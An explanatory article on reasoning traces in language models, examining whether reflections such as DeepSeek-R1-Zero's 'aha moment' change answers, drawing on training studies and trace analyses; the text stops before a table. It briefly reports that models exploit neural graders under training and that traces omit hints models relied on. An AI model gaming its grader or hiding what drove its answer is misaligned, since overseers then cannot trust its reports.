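# Functional and decorative steps in AI reasoning traces, and what "aha moments" show

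## Reasoning traces and the "aha moment" reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A trace for a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of words. The model restates the problem, tries a method, reaches a figure, and then often breaks off with something like "Wait, let me re-check". A reflection is a passage like this last one, in which the model checks, doubts or revises what it has already written. An "aha moment" is a reflection that someone presents as a sudden realisation that corrects the model's course. The phrase entered the field in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published such a passage from its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and attributed it to the way it had trained the model. Researchers have since run many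 experiments to find out whether such passages affect the model's answers.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to show how much long traces could achieve, but OpenAI kept the traces hidden. DeepSeek published its models' traces and weights, so outsiders could study them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compares the traces of DeepSeek-R1, the finished counterpart of R1-Zero, with the output of an ordinary language model. The ordinary model may write a few intermediate steps, but it usually follows one approach to the end without going back. R1 states the goal, breaks the problem down, reaches an interim answer and then goes over the problem again, sometimes many times, often starting the new round with "wait" or "alternatively". Many of the later rounds go back over earlier parts of the trace, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

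### Why writing steps can help

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running once through a fixed number of layers for each token. A model that has to answer immediately therefore gets the same limited amount of sequential computation for a hard question as for an easy one. Writing steps first gets around this limit because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for all later tokens. For example, the model can write a subtotal in one line and add to it in the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares the intermediate tokens to a recurrent state, a memory that a computation updates as it goes along.

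The gain from writing out steps can be stated exactly for idealised versions of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, answering without writing intermediate steps, can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by logic circuits whose depth does not grow with the input. This class excludes even the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the same kind of transformer can write T steps, and its internal representation grows slowly with the input, it can solve anything that a logic circuit of size T can solve, so very roughly, a written token can do the job of one gate.

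How much a trace helps also depends on its number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that a trace adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. With no limit on length, a transformer can imitate any computer program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in the proofs, the written tokens record the history of the machine the transformer is imitating, because the network has nowhere else to store it.

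*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test on grade-school word problems, in which a six-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% after researchers had trained it to answer without them. In the paper's own results, however, written steps helped only on benchmarks that need long sequential computation.

The proofs show only what a trace can do. They construct special transformers in which the tokens carry the computation by design, but a trained model may not write that way. It might rely on one sentence in ten, or write a page of working for a sum it could have done in a single pass. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that some steps in some traces matter, but no way to tell which ones.

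### Training on the final answer

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. Developers usually go on to train such a base model on worked solutions that people have written or checked. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe skipping that stage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's report published in *Nature* in September 2025. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, so they went directly to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

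Training used two simple rewards, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or whether code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, and the team deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy. They also chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because in their experience a model under large-scale training learns to exploit the grader.

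For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each output with the rest of its group. If output $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format, four have the right answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct outputs more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, while keeping each update small and the model close to an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

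Each output gets one number for its whole length. The line that solved the problem gets +1.73, as do the dead end before it and a check that the model wrote after its answer was already certain. No part of the reward depends on whether a step was used. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, made this objection in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. He called it "strange" to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the model had learned something about the process.

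The objection is right about how credit is assigned, but training can still spread useful habits without rewarding them directly. If, over thousands of questions, outputs that contain a check are correct more often than outputs that don't, checks will receive more positive advantages than negative ones and become more common. Harmless habits can spread the same way. A phrase that merely tends to appear in correct outputs gets the same credit, and R1-Zero's reward did not penalize unnecessary sentences. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that on a test of abstract puzzles, R1-Zero scored 14% with about 11,000 tokens per attempt, while R1, which had further training on curated examples, scored 15.8% with about 6,000. Comparing two different models is loose evidence, but it suggests that R1-Zero may not have needed every token.

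Even the growth in response length is partly due to the choice of algorithm. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes that PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, penalizes drift from the reference model at every token. These penalties add up over an output and may keep responses short. GRPO handles drift differently and avoids this effect.

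### The passage and what DeepSeek's team made of it

The passage comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x, \qquad a>1.$$

The model begins by squaring both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again, and gets the quartic $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. After a gap in the printed text, the famous line appears: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then proposes re-evaluating the problem step by step, writes the original equation again, and squares both sides again. The printed passage ends after the model writes that it could square a second time.

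The "aha moment" passage provides almost no evidence that the "Wait" changed anything. Every printed line before it is correct, the new start repeats the original first step, and DeepSeek's team did not print the model's final answer. Still, a second look could well correct a wrong answer on this problem. The quartic factors into $(x^2-x-a)(x^2+x+1-a)$, and because squaring can introduce false solutions, the roots must be tested against the original equation. Only one survives, so the sum is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$, but a solver who added all four roots of the quartic would get 0.

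*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) draws broad conclusions from the aha moment. It reports that the model "learns to allocate more thinking time" by re-evaluating its first approach, that reflection and the search for alternatives arise spontaneously, and that these behaviours significantly improve the model's reasoning. It also describes the moment as an aha moment for the researchers, and as a reminder that reinforcement learning might unlock "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". The *Nature* version is somewhat more restrained. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after referees' comments, and "new levels of intelligence" became "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs". The *Nature* version keeps the central claim that the aha moment "clearly shows the self-evolution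 process" of the model.

Guo and colleagues characterise the aha moment as a sudden increase in the word "wait" during reflections. According to their supplement, three people each listed words that signal reflection and combined their lists: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to seven-fold over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

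These counts are evidence that the text changed, weaker evidence that the model came to reflect more, and almost no evidence about whether reflecting helped. "But" and "however" occur in any kind of argument. The figures are also totals, and responses grew steadily longer over the same run, so the count would have risen even if the density of such words had stayed flat. At step 8,200 of 10,400, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that both scores and response length jumped as a result. The spike in "wait" starts at about the same point, so it may be due as much to that change of settings as to anything the model learned.

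On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end (71.0% in the January report). When the team had the model answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. This is strong evidence that the training worked, but it does not show which steps in the traces caused the gain, because training also changed the length of the traces, the reliability of the model's algebra, its choice of methods, and how often it wrote "wait". In Kambhampati's account, which does not require reflection, the base model already had the right answer somewhere among its guesses, and training made that answer the most likely one. To attribute any of the 62-point gain to a reflection, researchers would have to compare the same model on the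 same problem with and without that reflection.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the passage tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

One question is whether the step has a causal effect on the answer. An experimenter can test this by altering the trace.

Another question is whether a step reports the computation that the model actually performs, which the literature calls faithfulness. A step can affect the answer without being an accurate report. Kambhampati doubts that the tokens tell a reader much about the model's processing, even where they clearly help the model. A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models relied on a hint planted in the question and never mentioned it in the trace. ARC Prize found R1-Zero's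 traces largely coherent, but coherence is not evidence that the traces are faithful or that the model used them.

The last claim is that reinforcement learning created the behaviour. DeepSeek's supplement gives some reason for caution, since it acknowledges that the base model's training text already contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, along with answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu, Chen and colleagues also soon reported self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. But knowing where "wait" came from wouldn't establish what it does, because a habit could be useful or idle whether the model picked it up from the web or from reinforcement learning.

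### Functional and decorative steps

A step in a reasoning trace is one sentence or paragraph, depending on how a study divides the trace. A step is functional if its presence or content changes the model's final answer or the probability the model assigns to that answer. A decorative step reads like reasoning but has almost no measured effect on the final answer. Zhao and colleagues introduced the term "decorative" and call functional steps "true-thinking" steps. A functional step can also be a mistake that leads the model to a wrong answer.

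A step can matter in two ways. It is necessary if altering it, while leaving everything before it intact, changes the answer. It is sufficient if it can lead the model to its answer even when the earlier steps are corrupted. Both tests require finding out what the model would answer at a given point. Experimenters usually do this through early answering, which means stopping the trace partway, adding a cue such as "The final result is", and seeing what the model writes next.

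A small example shows why one needs to consider both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model cannot work out 37 × 24 without writing something down. Its trace has a calculation, "37 × 24 = 888", and then a check, "Wait, let me re-check. 37 × 20 is 740, 37 × 4 is 148, and together that makes 888." The model answers 888. If an experimenter blots out the figures in either step, the model still answers 888, because the number remains in the other step. If the experimenter blots out both, the model has to guess. So neither step is necessary, but either is sufficient. An experimenter who blotted out only one step at a time would wrongly conclude that both were idle, even though the model needs one of them to work out the answer.

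Whether the calculation appears necessary also depends on when the experimenter tests it. If the experimenter removes the calculation and makes the model answer immediately, before it writes the check, 888 appears nowhere in the trace and the calculation turns out to be necessary after all. The result also depends on what replaces the original. If the experimenter changes 888 to 878 in the calculation, the trace contains two conflicting results, 878 in the calculation and 888 in the check, and the answer will depend on which one influences the model more.

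The assumption at the start of the example may be false. A stronger model may be able to multiply 37 by 24 in a single pass. It would then answer 888 even with both steps blotted out, so both steps would be decorative, even though its trace could match the weaker model's word for word.

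## Training runs: whether reinforcement learning produces the moments

If reinforcement learning produced R1-Zero's reflections, the base model it started from should have reflected rarely or never. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection in several families of base model, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Microsoft's Rho-Math and Meta's Llama. They gave the models 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, collected eight responses per problem at each of ten temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token), and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's try again". They left out "wait", which DeepSeek's team had singled out, because it does not reliably signal reflection.

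Every model family except Llama used such phrases without any reinforcement learning, and Qwen used them most. Most small-scale attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen models, so an "aha moment" that appeared during reinforcement learning may have been something the model already did.

R1-Zero was not trained from any of these models. A month later, the same team tested the model it was trained from, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). They counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and a second language model flagged it, since each method alone made mistakes. DeepSeek-V3-Base gave reflective responses fairly often. On a problem about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." On another it wrote "Aha!" and then used an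 identity it had just found.

V3-Base is a good test case because, of all the models tested, it was the least likely to answer a bare question rather than continue the text. This suggests DeepSeek had done little to train it as an assistant. But its pretraining text contained reasoning traces, so these results don't show that a model would reflect if it had never seen any.

A model can correct itself without adopting a human-sounding tone. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never wrote anything like "Wait, wait. That's an aha moment". Presumably a model can also pick up the tone without correcting anything.

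### Reflections that lead nowhere

Liu and colleagues found four kinds of reflection in responses from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some reflections confirmed a right answer, some corrected a wrong one, some replaced a right answer with a wrong one (in one case, 12 with 4), and some repeated themselves without reaching a valid answer. The team called reflections "superficial" if they did not lead to a correct final answer. They also found that most reflection phrases from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared in wrong responses.

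That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The team later found that, with the same prompt template, this model solves only 33% of the problems in the MATH-500 test set, so reflections scattered at random would also have landed mostly in wrong responses. The label "superficial" also depends on the outcome. A serious check that fails counts as superficial, while an idle check of an answer the model was going to give anyway does not.

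A better comparison holds the question fixed. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. So reflection was common in R1-Zero but did not reliably indicate a better answer.

### Why responses grow

DeepSeek's team treated the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation by training Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (3, 5 and 7 make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7). The reward was 0 for an answer the scoring program could not read, 0.1 for a readable wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to earn the 0.1 by finishing within the token limit and putting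 the answer in the right place, so its responses became shorter. After that, it began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations, and its responses became longer.

The team mainly claimed that length grows because training optimises the reward, not because self-reflection emerges. But their account is closer to DeepSeek's than this suggests. The extra length came largely from retries, which are a form of reflection, and the team also wrote that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. Their evidence rules out only the idea that the jump in length marks when reflection first appears. In a second run, on mathematics problems, the number of reflection phrases did not consistently rise and fall with response length. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to ten base models, likewise reports that longer responses did not always come with more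 verification.

Part of the growth may come from the arithmetic of GRPO. The algorithm divides each output's contribution by its length, so every token in output $i$ gets a push proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the output's advantage and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The wrong outputs in the earlier example had an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong output is 500 tokens long, each token gets a push of about −0.0012, but if it is 5,000 tokens long, the push is only a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without the change. Response length still rose along with the reward, but it no longer kept climbing when the reward slowed down, and wrong answers became much shorter.

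This bias can't fully explain why R1-Zero's responses are longer. Dividing by length favours short correct answers, yet the average correct response grew from 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero. Wrong responses grew by almost the same factor, from 1,039 to 8,206. Some of the growth among correct responses must come from hard problems that only R1-Zero could solve, but an eightfold increase is large enough that the way the model worked may well have changed too.

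### What the base model has to bring

Unlike the studies discussed so far, which only observed reflection, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) changed it experimentally. The paper investigated why Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy under reinforcement learning on Countdown, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30% under identical training, although both started at a similarly low level. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did.

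To test whether this difference mattered, the team fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then ran the reinforcement learning again. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen. It did just as well when every example showed the right behaviours but reached a wrong answer. When the examples contained no reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30–35%.

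This is good evidence that a habit of checking and retrying helps a model learn from reinforcement learning, and that extra tokens alone do not. It doesn't show that each check matters, because a habit can help over thousands of training attempts even if most instances of it change nothing. Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well. The wording may matter less than the search, since Qwen later stopped writing remarks like "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" during training and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

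In the run where Llama had seen examples of all four behaviours, training led it to backtrack and verify more, but to set subgoals and work backwards from the target less. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. Without the examples, Llama showed little sign of these behaviours throughout training, which fits this view, but that run lasted only 250 steps.

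It is harder to tell whether a base model can catch a mistake than whether it uses the vocabulary of reflection. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests this ability on 40 checkpoints (saved copies) from the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open model with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. Each test gives the model a misleading chain of thought and checks whether the model's output explicitly reflects on it. In some tests a stronger model wrote the faulty reasoning, and in others it came from the tested model's own earlier wrong answers. The tests that use the model's own errors are closer to what an aha moment is supposed to involve.

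### A million traces from start to finish

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed reflection through whole training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on three tasks: mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which a car has to escape from a crowded grid. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. Every 50 steps they tested the current checkpoint on the same problems, with eight attempts per problem at each of four temperatures. The small model alone produced 723,200 traces, and the two larger ones added 320,000.

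The study looks for "shifts", which are rarer than reflections in general. A trace contains a shift if an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", is followed by a material change of plan, such as switching methods or rejecting an earlier result. A check that confirms the existing answer doesn't count. A program first searched for cues, and GPT-4o then judged whether a real revision followed. Any doubtful case counted as no shift.

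Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority vote of the human annotators was 0.79 on 20 traces, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high, but 20 traces are few, and the annotators agreed with one another much less (0.42 on average). People evidently find it hard to say what counts as a change of mind in a trace. The judge's instructions also included the line "Be conservative; these events are rare", which could have led it to undercount the events it was supposed to measure.

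A formal aha moment has to meet stricter conditions. For a given problem, let $p_k$ be the share of correct attempts at checkpoint $k$, let $s_k$ be the share of attempts with a shift, and let $p_k^{\text{shift}}$ be the accuracy of the attempts with a shift. An aha moment occurs at checkpoint $k$ if

$$p_i<\delta_1 \;\text{ and }\; s_i<\delta_2 \;\text{ for every earlier checkpoint } i, \qquad p_k^{\text{shift}}-p_k>\delta_3 .$$

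The model must have failed on the problem until now (prior failure) and rarely shifted on it (prior stability), and its attempts with a shift must now do better than its attempts overall (performance gain). All three thresholds are usually 0.125. With eight attempts per checkpoint, this means the model can't have solved the problem or shifted on it even once before.

The definition is a sensible way to formalize "sudden insight", but a single lucky attempt can satisfy it. If only one of eight attempts contains a shift, and it is the only correct one, then $p_k^{\text{shift}}$ is 1, $p_k$ is 0.125, and the gain is 87.5 percentage points. All five mathematics examples that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print have these numbers. In one of them, the model calculates an angle of −40°, writes that an angle should be positive, and answers 40.

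Even so, the formal detector fired on only 1.79% of samples. Ordinary shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces, and those traces were usually less accurate:

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
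| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Shifts did not become more frequent or more helpful as training went on. They also did not help when the model was uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of the small model's mathematics traces, those with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than those without one. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction.

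Rush Hour puzzles distort the pooled figures. The small model almost never solved one, so its Rush Hour traces can't show whether shifts help, yet they contain more than four-fifths of its shifts. Excluding these traces lowers the overall shift rate from 6.31% to about 2.8%. The gap in the small model's pooled accuracy (2.57% with a shift, 16.44% without) largely reflects how much harder Rush Hour was than the other two tasks, so the mathematics results are more useful for judging whether shifts help.

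### Failing traces attract reflections

Models may change course more often when their reasoning has already gone wrong. Traces with a shift could therefore be less accurate even if the shift itself helped.

Shifts in method can raise a model's overall accuracy even when the attempts that contain them are less accurate than the rest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem. Four reach the right answer without a shift. The other four run into a contradiction, and in each of them the model writes "wait" and tries another method, which leads to the right answer in one attempt. Accuracy is 25% in the attempts with a shift and 100% in those without, yet the shifts raised the number of correct attempts from four to five.

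d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did control for the problem, by comparing attempts at the same problem with one another. This shrank the accuracy gap in mathematics from 18.4 points to 8.3, so much of the raw gap arose because shifts cluster on hard problems. The control can't remove the rest of the difficulty, because in the example above all eight attempts are at the same problem. A fair comparison would need attempts that had gone equally wrong, some with a shift and some without.

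Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, come closer to this comparison. They used GPT-4o to label behaviours and errors in 15,282 responses from 15 models. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those in which the model corrected itself were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer. The team also sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, a newer model trained to reason at length. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those without it. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference in these traces (0.6 points).

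These figures point in the opposite direction from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's, but they are also correlations. A response that contains a real error and still ends correctly has nearly always revised the error somewhere, so "recovered" and "corrected itself" partly describe the same event. The judge also saw the right answer, which may have made it more likely to label a revision as a correction when the response ended correctly. The two studies also measure different things, since correcting one step counts as self-correction for Nyandwi and colleagues but not necessarily as a shift for d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. Given both studies, it is unsafe to conclude from the gap between 14.4% and 32.7% that reflection does harm.

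### Small models and short traces

The claim that shifts do not increase with training depends on how much the training changed the models. The runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't test R1-Zero's route from a base model. Over 950 steps, the small model's mathematics score rose from 31% to 35%, and the larger models gained 4.8 and 8.2 points over 500 steps. R1-Zero, by contrast, gained 62 points on AIME. If training barely changed what a model could do, we would expect it to barely change how often the model shifted. This also partly explains the shortage of formal aha moments, since few problems went from never solved to solved.

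The models also had little room to change methods. Mathematics responses were limited to 750 tokens, compared with tens of thousands for R1-Zero. A model that drops its method after 500 tokens has 250 left to start again and finish, so the cap itself could make changing methods less likely to succeed.

The shifts were also not entirely spontaneous. Unlike R1-Zero's prompt, the crossword prompt in this study included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. It also contained a worked example for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", with a wrong attempt, a rethink and the answer INSOLE. The same clue appears among the paper's examples of formal aha moments, and the model's "insight" repeats the worked example almost word for word. One clue accounts for 640 of the small model's crossword traces, and the judge found only about 1,000 crossword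 shifts in total. Copying from the prompt could therefore explain much of the higher accuracy of crossword traces with a shift, which is the only favourable result in the table.

The paper includes DeepSeek-R1 to show that its findings extend to a strong reasoning model, but it gives R1's shift rate on MATH-500 as 0.00–0.25% in the main text and 4.7–5.2% in the appendix. The appendix figure is probably right, since it agrees with the paper's summary of all models. For the small model at the highest temperature, the paper reports shifts in 2.2% of mathematics traces in one place and 0.3% in another, where a search for cue words alone flags only 1.2%. The 2.2% figure is inconsistent with that 1.2%, because a detector that requires both a cue and a revision should not flag more traces than one that requires only the cue.

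R1's accuracy is a stronger reason for caution, because it scored about 54% on MATH-500 and DeepSeek published 97.3%. The most likely explanation is a tight token limit, since the mathematics prompt stated a hard cap of 750 tokens and R1 received matched prompts. Liu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output) scored 88.1% on MATH-500 with about 8,000 tokens but 60.1% with about 3,000.

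If R1 did write at its usual length, the detector would have missed much of the output, because the judge read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace. R1-Zero's correct responses to MATH problems average nearly 5,000 characters and its wrong ones over 8,000, and models like these tend to go back over their work late in the trace. Either way, the R1 figures are weak evidence of how R1 reflects under normal conditions.

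### A forced second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried to cause reconsideration instead of waiting for it. After the small model had answered, they queried it again with the same settings and an added line: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass repaired 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones.

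Chance alone would not produce this result, since drawing a new answer should spoil about as many answers as it fixes. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of reconsidering, because the second pass also gave the model another full allowance of tokens, which matters a lot when the first was only 750. To show that the added line caused the result, the experiment would need a comparison with a second pass that used neutral wording, or with a first pass that had twice as many tokens.

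The benefit also varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2, because it corrected 27,106 wrong answers and changed 36,439 right answers to wrong ones. On crosswords, the small model gained less than half a point.

The paper recommends forcing a second pass when the model is uncertain. A second pass raised accuracy by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth of the small model's mathematics traces and by 5.8 points in the rest, but the uncertain traces also had more wrong answers to repair. With controls for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second pass in the full mathematics data (p = 0.15). It did predict success in a smaller test on 500 problems with three other wordings, so uncertainty is a promising trigger for a second pass, but the evidence is mixed.

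### New, more frequent or better timed

The evidence is against the claim that reflection "emerged" in R1-Zero, if "emerged" means that reinforcement learning created a behaviour the base model did not have. That base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait", and it sometimes retried a failed approach. Other models may differ. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the first "aha moments" in small models outside the Qwen family, so Qwen's habits alone do not explain these moments.

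If producing "aha moments" means making reflection more frequent, reinforcement learning did so in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues found more reflection in R1-Zero than in its base model, in line with DeepSeek's own word counts. Training a model to imitate long reasoning traces can also increase reflection. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3 that had the same base model and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The version trained to imitate long reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, while the version trained to imitate ordinary answers did so in 1.0%. Many released reasoning models go through such imitation training before reinforcement learning, which may therefore contribute little to their reflections.

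Training may improve the timing of reasoning steps. A base model may be able to check a result or drop a method but do so at the wrong moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building hybrids of base and trained models. The base model generates the text while the trained model processes the same text. Where the two would choose different next tokens, a classifier uses the trained model's internal activations to pick one of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result, and the experimenters shift the base model's activations in the direction that brings out that behaviour.

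For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and trained model, with nudges applied to only about 5–12% of tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model. Choosing the behaviour at random reduced the share of the gap closed to 20–28%. For models that had learned by imitating R1, the hybrids closed only about a tenth of the gap, which suggests that imitation teaches behaviours the base model lacks.

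Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Their result supports this, but the trained model is used at every token, so the hybrid may get more from it than timing. On harder mathematics, the hybrids of the two larger models closed only about half to three-fifths of the gap, so reinforcement learning had taught those models something that the nudges did not capture. The behaviours also include ordinary steps such as calculation, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from reflection.

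Better timing of reflection would still reconcile results that otherwise look contradictory. Liu and colleagues found frequent reflection in base models but little sign that it helped. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces on the same problem, self-correction was associated with an advantage of 27 points in the reasoning model but only 8 in its ordinary counterpart. Reflection can save the answer if it comes just after an error, but the same words after a correct result can at best leave the answer unchanged.

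## Finished traces: how often a reflection changes the answer

To find out how often a reflection follows an error, a researcher needs to know the model's answer before and after the reflection. Both answers are often visible in long traces, because models tend to write down an answer well before they stop. For example, a model may write "so m + n = 38" and then continue for another thousand tokens. The researcher can mark each candidate answer as right or wrong, then classify the text between consecutive candidates as one of four transitions: right to right, wrong to right, right to wrong, or wrong to wrong.

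Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, applied this method to eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read the traces and listed the candidate answers, and a rule-based program marked each one right or wrong. The extracting model only had to recognise lines that answered the question, not solve the problems. Human annotators checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94%.

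Kang and colleagues count everything between one candidate answer and the next as reflection, whatever its wording. They call a reflection confirmatory if it leaves a right answer right or repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. Kang and colleagues write that reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but their table of token counts implies about 15% to 41%. The final answer was right only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the first candidate.

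Part of the confirmatory share comes from the extraction method. gpt-oss-120b had instructions to record an answer every time the reasoning model restated it. If the reasoning model writes "thus m + n = 38" and puts 38 in a box on the next line, the repetition counts as a confirmatory reflection, although the model has checked nothing.

### What a 2% share can hide

A model that is usually right has few errors to correct, so most of its reflections will confirm its answer no matter how good it is at finding errors.

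Suppose a model writes 200 traces, each with a first candidate answer and then five reflections, for 1,000 reflections in total. In 160 traces, the first answer is right and stays right. In 20, the first answer is wrong, the first reflection corrects it, and the other four confirm the new answer. In the remaining 20, the answer is wrong throughout. Only 20 of the 1,000 reflections, or 2%, are corrective. But only 120 reflections follow a wrong answer (the 20 that correct it and 100 that do not), so 17% of the reflections that could correct an answer do so. Half of the traces that start wrong end right, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

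The real gains were much smaller than ten points, so the models in the study were worse at correcting themselves than this imaginary one. Dividing each model's average gain by its share of wrong first answers gives a rough correction rate of 7% to 19%, after subtracting the right answers that became wrong. That is still low, but higher than "under 2%" suggests.

The averages also hide a large difference between benchmarks. This table gives the percentage of first and final answers that were right on the hard AIME 2024 problems and on the easier MATH-500:

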